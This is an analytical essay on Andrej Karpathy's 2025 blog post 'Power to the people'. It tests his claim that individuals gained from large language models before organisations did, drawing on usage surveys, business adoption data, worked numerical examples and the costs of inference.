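# Karpathy's essay "Power to the people": who benefits first from large language models

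## What the essay claims, and whether technology usually spreads from the top down

*Power to the people* is a short essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about who benefits first from a new technology. He posted it on his blog on 7 April 2025. Karpathy argued that powerful technologies usually start with governments or armies, pass through companies and reach ordinary people last. He called this top-down diffusion, where diffusion means the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of society. He thought the opposite had happened with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Individuals were getting most of the benefit, while companies and governments lagged behind. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known LLM product.

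Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team behind Autopilot. He left Tesla in 2022 and became one of the most widely followed teachers of AI. In May 2026, a year after writing the essay, he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic to work on the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

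### The argument and its evidence

The essay comes down to four claims:

1. Powerful technologies start out scarce, expensive and hard to use, so governments usually get them first and individuals last.
2. LLMs arrived cheap or free, easy to use, and open to anyone with a phone or a computer.
3. Individuals therefore gained first, and gained more than organisations did.
4. This lasts only while money cannot buy a much better model.

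The claim about history matters less to the argument than its place at the start of the essay suggests. If it were false, individuals could still have gained first from LLMs, and only the statement that this reverses a pattern and has no precedent would be wrong. Cheap access doesn't establish the third claim either, since a company can open the same web page as anyone else. Karpathy therefore has to explain separately why organisations benefit less, and he gives three reasons, all to do with how organisations work.

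His evidence is mostly about how many people use the technology. ChatGPT, he wrote, was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, with 400 million weekly users who wrote, coded, translated and studied with it. An OpenAI spokesperson had given that number for February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and by mid-April Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was suggesting that the user base had doubled in a few weeks. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early December, Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) put the weekly figure at about 1.2 billion, of whom roughly one in twelve pays. Most users still pay nothing, which supports Karpathy's claim that the technology is cheap.

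Karpathy gave no figures for organisations. Fortune reported 2 million paying business users when ChatGPT had 400 million users overall, but the business figure counts only paid seats, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT at work without telling their employer, who are counted only in the total.

### Six technologies and their first users

Karpathy named six technologies that, in his view, spread from the top down. The table shows where each began and how it reached the home.

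| Technology | Who developed it | First users | Arrival in households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Scientists, private inventors and their companies | Telegraph services, armies, city businesses, rich homes | About half of US homes by the mid-1920s |
| Cryptography | States and armies over centuries; British intelligence and US universities for the public-key methods of the 1970s | Diplomats and armies, later banks | Mid-1990s, inside web browsers |
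| Computers | Engineers on wartime government contracts | Code-breakers and artillery planners, 1940s | From 1977; about half of US homes by 2000 |
| Flight | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Exhibition flyers and armies | As airline passengers, mostly after 1945 |
| Internet | Researchers on US Defense Department money, 1969 | University and defence researchers | Mid-1990s; about two in five US homes by 2000 |
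| GPS | US Defense Department; first satellite in 1978 | The US military, then surveyors | 2000s, in cars and phones |

GPS fits the top-down pattern best. The internet, computers and cryptography fit well enough, although the first users of the internet's forerunner were mostly academics funded by the military rather than the military itself. Even experts did not foresee computers spreading to households. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armies absorb broad technologies, cites a US Commerce Department survey from the late 1940s that estimated the entire country needed about 100 mainframes.

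Electricity is a poor fit for Karpathy's pattern because it did not start with governments, although businesses and the wealthy did get it before everyone else. Thomas Edison's private company opened its Pearl Street power station in lower Manhattan in September 1882 with 82 customers and 400 lamps, and two years later it served 508 customers with more than 10,000 lamps. The forts in New York harbour got dynamos for their searchlights in 1898, according to Ding and Dafoe. Armies did have some earlier uses for electricity. In the war of 1870, the French lit up the Prussian siege lines around Paris with searchlights, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly. But Ding and Dafoe class electricity, with the steam engine, among the technologies whose development began in commerce, and they argue that armies then depended on civilian industry to make use of it. Ordinary households waited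 decades for a connection.

Flight is a mixed case. The US War Department put $50,000 into Samuel Langley's flying machine, which fell into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later two bicycle makers, Orville and Wilbur Wright, flew an aeroplane they had paid for themselves. The department turned down their early approaches and didn't buy an aeroplane from them until 1909. Governments mattered more in the later development of aircraft. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, by the economist Vernon Ruttan, reviews the American record and concludes that the aircraft, computer, internet and space industries would all have developed much later without military research and purchases. Ruttan's 2006 book of the same name includes GPS under the space industries, so four of Karpathy's six examples are on his list.

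Ruttan's book is the best scholarly support for the historical claim, but it is weaker than it looks. *Review article: Is war necessary for economic growth?* found the book's research too casual to support its conclusions and noted that it covers only the United States after the Second World War. Ruttan also asked who paid for development, and a government can pay for a technology that other people use first.

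Whether technology usually spreads from the top down also depends on which technologies are counted. Game hardware spread from consumers to institutions. Nvidia sold graphics chips to video-game players in the 1990s, long before those chips' descendants were used to train LLMs, and in 2010 a US Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer out of more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles. Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004, and companies and governments joined years later. ChatGPT grew faster than Facebook. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach the same mark. BNN Bloomberg puts it at six years, which is correct only if counted from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

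LLMs also began in company laboratories before reaching the public. Google was using a forerunner, BERT, in its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI was offering GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The technology spread from companies to individuals, much as electric light had, but far faster and at a far lower price to the user.

In Karpathy's account, the speed with which individuals found uses for large language models is more unusual than the slow start inside organisations. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, and Ding and Dafoe stress how long the benefits of such technologies take to arrive. Industry had its first usable dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after factory owners had rearranged their buildings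 around individual electric motors. ChatGPT was less than two and a half years old when Karpathy wrote. Given this history, modest effects on companies at that age are roughly what we would expect, whoever adopted the technology first.

### Adoption, benefit and power

Adopting a technology is different from benefiting from it, and both are different from gaining power, meaning the ability to decide outcomes for others. Ding and Dafoe give an example of how far these can diverge. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was so weak that its forces could not take full advantage of electrification. Russia's output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. For the same reason, Ding and Dafoe do not count an army's purchase of one dynamo as successful diffusion.

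Karpathy moves between these without saying so. The 400 million weekly users are evidence of adoption, but he uses them to support the claim that ordinary people are getting the larger share of the benefit, without measuring the benefit to either side. He then says the technology multiplies an individual's "power level", by which he seems to mean what a person can do without hiring an expert, such as write a program, approach a legal document or analyse data. In the last lines he turns this into "Power to the people", a political slogan about who is in charge.

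We can infer fairly safely from adoption that people benefit, because they don't return to a tool every week for years if it does nothing for them, though we don't know how much they benefit. It is much less safe to infer that they gain power, because power is relative. A tenant who can now understand a lease without a lawyer is better off, but whether she has more power over her landlord depends on what the landlord is using.

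The answer also depends on who controls the tool. In 2022 ordinary people got access to a service, while the companies kept the models. Karpathy described this arrangement two months after the essay, in a talk called *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He said LLMs are so expensive to run that they are centralized in the cloud, and everyone else connects to them as a "thin client", a terminal with little computing power of its own. He compared this to the 1960s, when users shared time on a distant mainframe, and said the personal computing revolution had not yet happened for LLMs. Training them takes very large investments, and the technical secrets are increasingly concentrated in a few laboratories. He called it an "intelligence brownout" when the leading models go offline.

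In the same talk he said that LLMs were in the hands of all of us rather than of a few governments and corporations. Both descriptions can be true, since this one is about who uses the models and the other is about who controls them. Some models can be downloaded and run by anyone, and the essay briefly mentions local machines, but in the talk he described the open alternative as still early. Use and control were also separate for GPS, which is on his list. Civilians used the signal for years while the US military controlled the satellites, and until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own.

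### From boiling an egg to writing software

Karpathy restated his thesis twice in 2025, first in this talk. The video page for *Software Is Changing (Again)*, dated 19 June 2025, links to the essay. In the talk he framed the thesis in terms of adoption, saying that governments and corporations are typically the "first users" of a new technology because it is new and expensive. He contrasted the military's use of early computers for ballistics with his own use of an LLM to ask how to boil an egg.

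He spent more of the talk on programming. Everyone is now a programmer, he said, because people can instruct a computer in English. Earlier in the year he had coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain language and letting the model write the code. One of his own examples only partly supports this claim. He built an app called MenuGen, which takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and produces pictures of the dishes, and had a demonstration running on his laptop within hours. Making it a real product, with logins, payments and a web address, took another week, nearly all of it spent clicking through the settings of other companies' services. Since even a former director of AI at Tesla needed that long, a beginner would probably have stopped at the demonstration.

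By December, vibe coding had become Karpathy's main example. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) called it "yet another example" of the essay's argument, because programming was no longer reserved for trained professionals. The review also made a stronger historical claim. In April, Karpathy had written that powerful technologies "usually" came from the top down, but now he said LLMs stood in sharp contrast to all other technology so far. Facebook and the graphics chip are enough to refute this stronger version.

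In the same passage, he conceded that vibe coding also lets professionals write a great deal of software that would otherwise not exist. His examples were a custom text-processing component in Rust, a programming language he had not learned well enough to write it himself, and whole throwaway apps built only to find a single bug. In a later post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically had worked since. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said in a later talk that vibe coding raises the floor of what everyone can do in software, while "agentic engineering" lets professionals go faster and keep their old standard of quality, with a ceiling that he thinks is very high. That leaves open which group gains more, whereas in the essay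 he had concluded that ordinary people do.

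## Why individuals were said to gain more than organisations

Karpathy gave three reasons why an organisation gets less out of an LLM than a person does. The main one was that the models of April 2025 had "quasi-expert" knowledge of a very wide range of subjects, but were also "shallow and fallible". A company already employs people who know those subjects properly. An LLM can help its lawyers draft clauses more quickly and save its programmers from writing routine code, so the company gets a little better at work it could already do. A person is usually an expert in one thing at most, so an LLM that is passable at law or programming lets her do things she couldn't do before.

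Organisations also work under more constraints and have less room for error. New software at a bank has to fit with old systems, security rules, privacy law and the work of other departments, and it is hard to get all of that into a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. A faulty app that someone builds for her own use may not matter much, but an employee may lose his job over one bad hallucination, a falsehood that the model presents as fact.

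The last reason is inertia. Large organisations retrain their staff slowly, departments fight over territory when things change quickly, and bureaucracy slows everything down.

The three reasons should fade at different speeds. More capable models would weaken the argument that their knowledge is shallow, and more reliable ones would make organisations' constraints less of a problem. Organisational inertia has little to do with the models and could last much longer, as it did when factories adopted electric motors.

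### Ten tasks, one person and one firm

Karpathy put no numbers on the argument about shallowness, but an invented example shows how it works and where it fails. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and performance on each is scored from 0 to 1. A person scores 0.9 on her own speciality and 0.1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 1.8. A firm with an expert for every task scores 9.0. Both have the same model, and each uses it only on tasks where it would score higher than they would alone.

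| Model's score on each task | Person's total | Firm's total | Firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

At 0.6 the model is worse than every expert in the firm, so the firm gains nothing while the person more than triples her total. As the model improves from 0.6 to 0.9, she keeps gaining and the firm still gains nothing. Above 0.9 the model is better than the experts, and each improvement helps both equally. So if both have the same model, better quality alone never makes the firm gain more than the person.

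The example leaves out how much work each can pay for, which still separates the person from the firm when expertise no longer does. At 0.95, the person can have one contract checked as well as the firm can, but the firm may be able to pay to have ten thousand checked. The example also ignores the chance that an expert working with a model does better than either alone, which would favour the firm because it has an expert for everything.

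### What people use it for

The most detailed data on individual use come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose. They estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, so the study can't compare individuals with companies that buy their own version.

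Karpathy's list of what people could suddenly do included building apps, analysing data and reading difficult research papers. In OpenAI's data on ChatGPT use, programming was a small share, while practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. About half of all messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. Most people seem to have gained a source of advice, which is useful but a smaller change than gaining the skills of a new profession. Work use was also more common among educated people in well-paid professional jobs, who had the least need for outside expertise.

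Most ChatGPT use is personal in poorer countries as well. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal use made up 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, 62% in India and 64% in Brazil. The rest were for work or coursework.

Complaints about banks and lenders give a closer test of whether LLMs help people who lack an expert. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used word statistics to estimate how much text an LLM had written or substantially changed. In complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the share reached about 18% by August 2024. It was 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates than the state median and 17.4% in the others. This fits Karpathy's argument, but the gap is small and the comparison is between areas, not people.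 The gap between highly urban areas (18.2%) and other areas (10.9%) was larger.

The same study offers some evidence against the claim that companies lagged. About 24% of the text of corporate press releases on Newswire, a large distribution service, was written with help from LLMs. The rise began three to four months after ChatGPT's launch, as it did for consumer complaints. In United Nations press releases, the share reached nearly 14%. Press releases don't need to connect to old computer systems, and someone reads them before they go out. Organisations adopted LLMs for this simple work about as fast as the public did, which suggests that the constraints Karpathy described matter more than inertia.

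### Who is left out

Karpathy in effect called the technology's distribution "shockingly" even, reversing the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is here but not evenly distributed. Microsoft's figures make that hard to accept. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest AI diffusion survey. The share was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States. It was 28.8% in the Global North and averaged 16.2% across the Global South, and the gap between the two was still widening.

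Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up anonymised activity on its own platforms to each country's population aged 15 to 64, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Its coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is limited. The estimates are consistent with OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones in May 2025, because a country growing fast from a very small base can still fall further behind in percentage points.

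The essay's claim that LLMs "speak anyone's native language" is wrong if taken literally. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models, and Chittagonian, with about 13 million, had one. English was gaining up to 50,000 a year. Snapshots from 2020 to 2025 show the divide growing.

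The number of models built for a language is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT handles it, though. One large commercial model may cope with Nigerian Pidgin even if hardly anyone has built a separate model for it, and Occhini and colleagues say that they measure effort, not quality. When they left out multilingual models and datasets, resources were even more concentrated in a few languages. Their evidence is enough to reject "anyone's", but it doesn't show how many people get a poor service.

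### What it is worth to them

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 to estimate how much they valued AI tools. Each user got one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who refused at each price, the researchers estimated an average value of $124.50 a month per user, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. By July the total had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, because there were more users, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

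Individual answers varied widely around that average. The median was about $11.40, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that much or less, while twelve per cent turned down even $500. A smaller survey by the same team in December 2024 had found a median of 52 cents. Four months later, Karpathy wrote that the average person had never experienced such a dramatic technological "unlock". The surveys' offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most. Still, a median of 52 cents is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's description of the average person.

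Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gain, since the $172 billion far exceeds the $14.2 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. But this compares users with the companies that sell AI, whereas Karpathy compared them with the companies that use it, which the survey did not cover. Nearly half of the respondents also used AI for work, so part of what they value may benefit their employers too.

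In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) takes almost the opposite view to Karpathy's. He calls today's AI "primarily a tool to serve the elite" and thinks it has brought most people only very small benefits, such as better search and amusing pictures. Earlier industrial revolutions, by contrast, gave ordinary households cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing. During a few weeks off for his wedding, Lambert used AI only for search and for creative work such as a seating chart.

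The low median supports his view. But his "elite" is large, because it means people in knowledge work, which he estimates is roughly half of the US economy. The survey results also don't closely follow privilege. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and a college degree made no clear difference. The people who gain a lot are those who have found a use for it, often in their jobs. Frequency of use mattered most. The median value for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent users, and using AI at work added about $9.

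### What organisations have got from it

The best official figures on business use come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. With the wider question, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

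Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. This gap supports Karpathy less strongly than it appears to, because much of it comes from the number of very small businesses. The 18% figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts the share at 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

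The largest firms are the most likely to use AI, even though inertia should make them the slowest to adopt it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Regulation doesn't seem to keep firms from using AI either. In May, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used it, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

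However, a large firm can answer yes if a single department uses AI, so the survey is a poor measure of how widely the firm uses it. Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring this by looking at how much of the text in job advertisements was written with help from LLMs. Among organisations that advertised only a job or two a year, the share was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. Across all employers, a sample dominated by large ones, it was 3 to 4%. Inertia may therefore affect how much of a big firm's work AI changes more than whether the firm uses AI at all.

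Executives report little benefit from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, yet nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years. This is the best evidence for Karpathy's view that the effect on companies was muted. However, executives may not notice small gains, and the survey ended too early to capture much of the effect of the coding agents that began to work well around December 2025.

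Companies might have gained most in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

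The comparison between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. The fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large drop.

Demirer and colleagues put the drop down to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0 would mean not at all. To see what 0.25 implies, take one stage of production in which code (A) and human review (H) carry equal weight and both start at 1. The standard formula for output is then

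Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption chosen for simplicity, but with any weights there is a ceiling that more code cannot lift.

This is close to Karpathy's argument about constraints, except that the study tracks individual developers and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. The bottleneck evidently holds back individuals as well as organisations, and Karpathy ran into it himself when he put MenuGen online. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. More people can now build an app. Many of the new apps have almost no users, though that needn't matter to someone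 who built one for herself.

Karpathy's division between individuals and organisations also does not hold in the workplace. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 58% of people who use AI said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, while only 26% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy. Microsoft sells AI to employers, so the 58% figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, many of the individuals who gained new abilities were employees using them for their employer, who shares the benefit whether or not its leaders have a plan.

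### Where the models are no longer shallow

A year after the essay, Karpathy described the technology as improving unevenly. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 April, he contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which stumbled over silly questions, with its top paid coding agent, which could work for an hour to restructure a whole body of code or find and exploit security flaws. Willison added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which many users would not guess. Karpathy thought that even people who paid for the best models would see less improvement in ordinary search, writing and advice than in programming, mathematics and research.

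Karpathy gave two causes. The first is that a program either passes its checks or fails them, which makes code well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Essays are much harder to score automatically. The second is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their people on it.

"Shallow" was a fair description of LLMs in April 2025, but it no longer fits the best models in these technical fields. If the model's programming score in the ten-task example rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and its other scores stay at 0.6, the firm's total rises from 9.0 to 9.05. The total for a person who specialises in something other than programming rises from 6.3 to 6.65, so she still gains more in quality. But she may want only one small program, while a software company has millions of lines of code to maintain and can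 use the better model on all of them. The business customers who drew the developers' attention to programming also have the most programming to do.

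## Whether money can buy a better model

In the ten-task example, the person and the firm have the same model. Karpathy's argument assumes this too, and near the end of the essay he admitted that it might not last. Who benefits, he wrote, depends heavily on the "dynamic range" of AI performance, meaning how much performance rises with spending. For any one task, we can define it as the difference between what the largest budget buys and what an ordinary user's budget buys:

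D = P(s_max) − P(s_user)

where P(s) is the best performance available for a budget of s.

In April 2025 Karpathy thought that spending more money bought little or no improvement in the model. "Money can't buy better ChatGPT", he wrote, and Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, as everyone else. Once money could buy a dramatically better model, he expected large organisations to use their resources to buy more intelligence. Rich people might also split away from the rest of society, with their children tutored by "GPT-8-pro-max-high" and other people's children by "GPT-6 mini".

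How much better the most expensive model is than a free one varies a great deal from task to task. A free model can already explain how to boil an egg, so the most expensive one has almost nothing to add, but the difference could be enormous on a task like rewriting a bank's old software.

Karpathy listed three forces that increase the dynamic range: training larger models on more data, letting a trained model compute for longer on each request (test-time scaling), and running a model many times on the same problem and combining the results.

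Larger training runs don't have to make access unequal. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over a billion users, so it may make sense to offer all of them the better model. Longer computation and repeated attempts, however, cost money on every request. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, two months before Karpathy's essay. He wrote that access to the best AI would become unequal if progress came from costly computation at the moment of use.

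### What twenty tries are worth

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of tries, the tries are independent, and a computer can check the answers. The chance that n tries all fail is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For twenty tries that is 98.8%, although the model itself is no better. The user pays for only about five tries on average, because they can stop at the first correct answer.

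Extra tries are worth less if the check makes mistakes. If 20 out of 100 answers are right, and the check passes all of them plus 8 of the 80 wrong ones, then only 71% of the answers that pass are right. Paying for more tries doesn't raise that percentage.

Extra tries also help less if the model keeps failing at the same tasks. An overall success rate of 20% might mean that the model solves half of all tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. In that case, no number of tries will raise the share of tasks it solves above 50%.

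| Tries | Independent, perfect check | Check passes one wrong answer in ten | Half the tasks out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 46% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 71% | 50% |

A user who has no way to check the twenty answers can pick the most common one. This works well if the wrong answers are all different. But if the model makes one particular mistake 30% of the time and gives the right answer less often than that, the mistake will usually be the most common answer, and more tries make this more likely.

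So extra spending should help most in programming and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers can sort good answers from bad ones. A tenant who asks about her lease has no such test. Companies try to make up for this by paying for more agents to review the work. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an event on running agents in very large numbers, where the software founder Clement Pang recommended pairing an agent that draws up a plan with another that only criticises it. Pang also said that agents reviewing code without having seen the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option the first agent had missed. This is a practitioner's tip, unsupported by measurements, but if it works, large budgets also have some advantage on problems whose answers a computer can't check.

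### What makes good models cheaper

Karpathy named distillation as one force that works against the advantage of having more money. Developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model ends up better than its size would suggest and costs much less to run. Open-weight models also help, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them without permission.

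The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In August 2025 it had estimated that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. Both estimates are now more than a year old, and they leave out any models that the leading companies have not released.

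The faster the best models improve, the more a lag of a few months matters. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures them by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. 凤凰网's *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI* (2026), a Chinese article on Karpathy's later views, cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.35 times as long, and one twelve months ahead can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long.

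Prices have fallen too. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, reported a new price war in September, around the releases of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, gives prices at the top of the market, where companies charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, cost $125 per million tokens of output. By late November the highest public list price was $40, which Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their best public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

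Lower prices reduce the dynamic range on some tasks and increase it on others. If a user can afford one try and a firm can afford twenty, cutting the price to a third lets them afford three and sixty. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, the user's chance of success rises from 20% to 49%, while the firm's was already close to 100%, so the gap shrinks from 79 percentage points to 51. On a much harder task, which the model solves 1% of the time, the user's chance rises from 1% to 3% and the firm's from 18% to 45%, so the gap grows from 17 points to 42.

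Cheaper AI therefore brings ordinary users closer to firms on tasks that are already fairly easy for the model, while firms pull further ahead on the hardest tasks whose answers a computer can check. Open-weight models have the same limitation, because a person who downloads one still has to pay for the computers and electricity used in each extra try.

### What money bought in 2025 and what it buys now

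Taken literally, "Money can't buy better ChatGPT" was wrong when Karpathy wrote it. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT Pro for $200 a month since December 2024, and subscribers got a version of its o1 model that computed for longer on hard questions, which is a form of test-time scaling.

The line was still a fair description of most people's experience, though. The extra computation helped mainly with difficult mathematics, science and programming, and few users asked for help with problems of that kind. Even in programming, paying for AI didn't reliably make people faster. In a randomised experiment with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro, a paid code editor. The experiment compared AI with no AI rather than a cheap model with an expensive one, so it supports Karpathy only indirectly.

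Gates was an unlucky example, because he saw one of OpenAI's models before the public did. In a March 2023 essay, he described watching it answer 59 out of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT and six months before that of GPT-4. He was there because OpenAI had invited him, not because he had paid, and ordinary users couldn't have bought the same access at any price.

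By late 2026 consumers could pay nothing, $20 or $200 a month, according to Parekh. The free tier can be far behind. The ChatGPT voice mode that Karpathy had contrasted with paid coding agents reported a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, and Willison identified it as a GPT-4o-era model. So a year after Karpathy wrote that Gates and everyone else shared GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode was still using a model of that generation.

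The $200 plan is a bargain for anyone who uses it fully. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that its monthly limit is worth about $2,500 at OpenAI's and Anthropic's per-token prices, or roughly 60 million tokens from a top model. Businesses that build AI into their own software usually pay by the token, so a heavy individual user can get the same computation for about a twelfth of the list price. Individuals have this advantage only up to the plan's limit, beyond which it passes to whoever can afford to keep paying.

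Some people do run into the limit. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) recounts a podcast from March 2026 in which Karpathy said that he had almost stopped writing code by hand. As a doctoral student he had worried about leaving his graphics processors idle, and now he worried about not using enough tokens. 凤凰网 also reproduces figures from the investment firm a16z, in which the top 1% of paying users account for 19.5% of consumer AI revenue and the bottom half for 16.6%. On average, a user in the top 1% therefore spends nearly 60 times as much as one in the bottom half. A few people evidently find it worthwhile to spend heavily, but the figures don't measure how much better their results are.

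Parekh compares the $200 plan with a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A subscriber who used the plan to its limit, evenly through the month, would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. At the public list price, 31 million tokens cost about $1,240, which a small company and some individuals could pay, so the tenfold difference is smaller than it sounds. But they could not buy access to the model used in the run, because Anthropic had not released it.

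### Models that are not for sale

Karpathy expected price to determine who could use better models. In 2026, developers began choosing who could use their strongest models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less clear that the model was much better at finding them.

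For most uses, this restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. That day Willison quoted Karpathy, who by then worked for Anthropic, telling people they could ask it for anything, including apps for a single project and "giant research projects". People willing to pay could now use a kind of model that only chosen organisations could use in the spring, except for requests that Anthropic considered too dangerous.

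Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users at first. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that Google had announced a model that topped a leading benchmark index but that the public couldn't use. He blamed poor marketing and expected people to get access some weeks later. A delay of that length matters little to someone who wants help with a lease, though it might matter to a company competing with one of the selected users.

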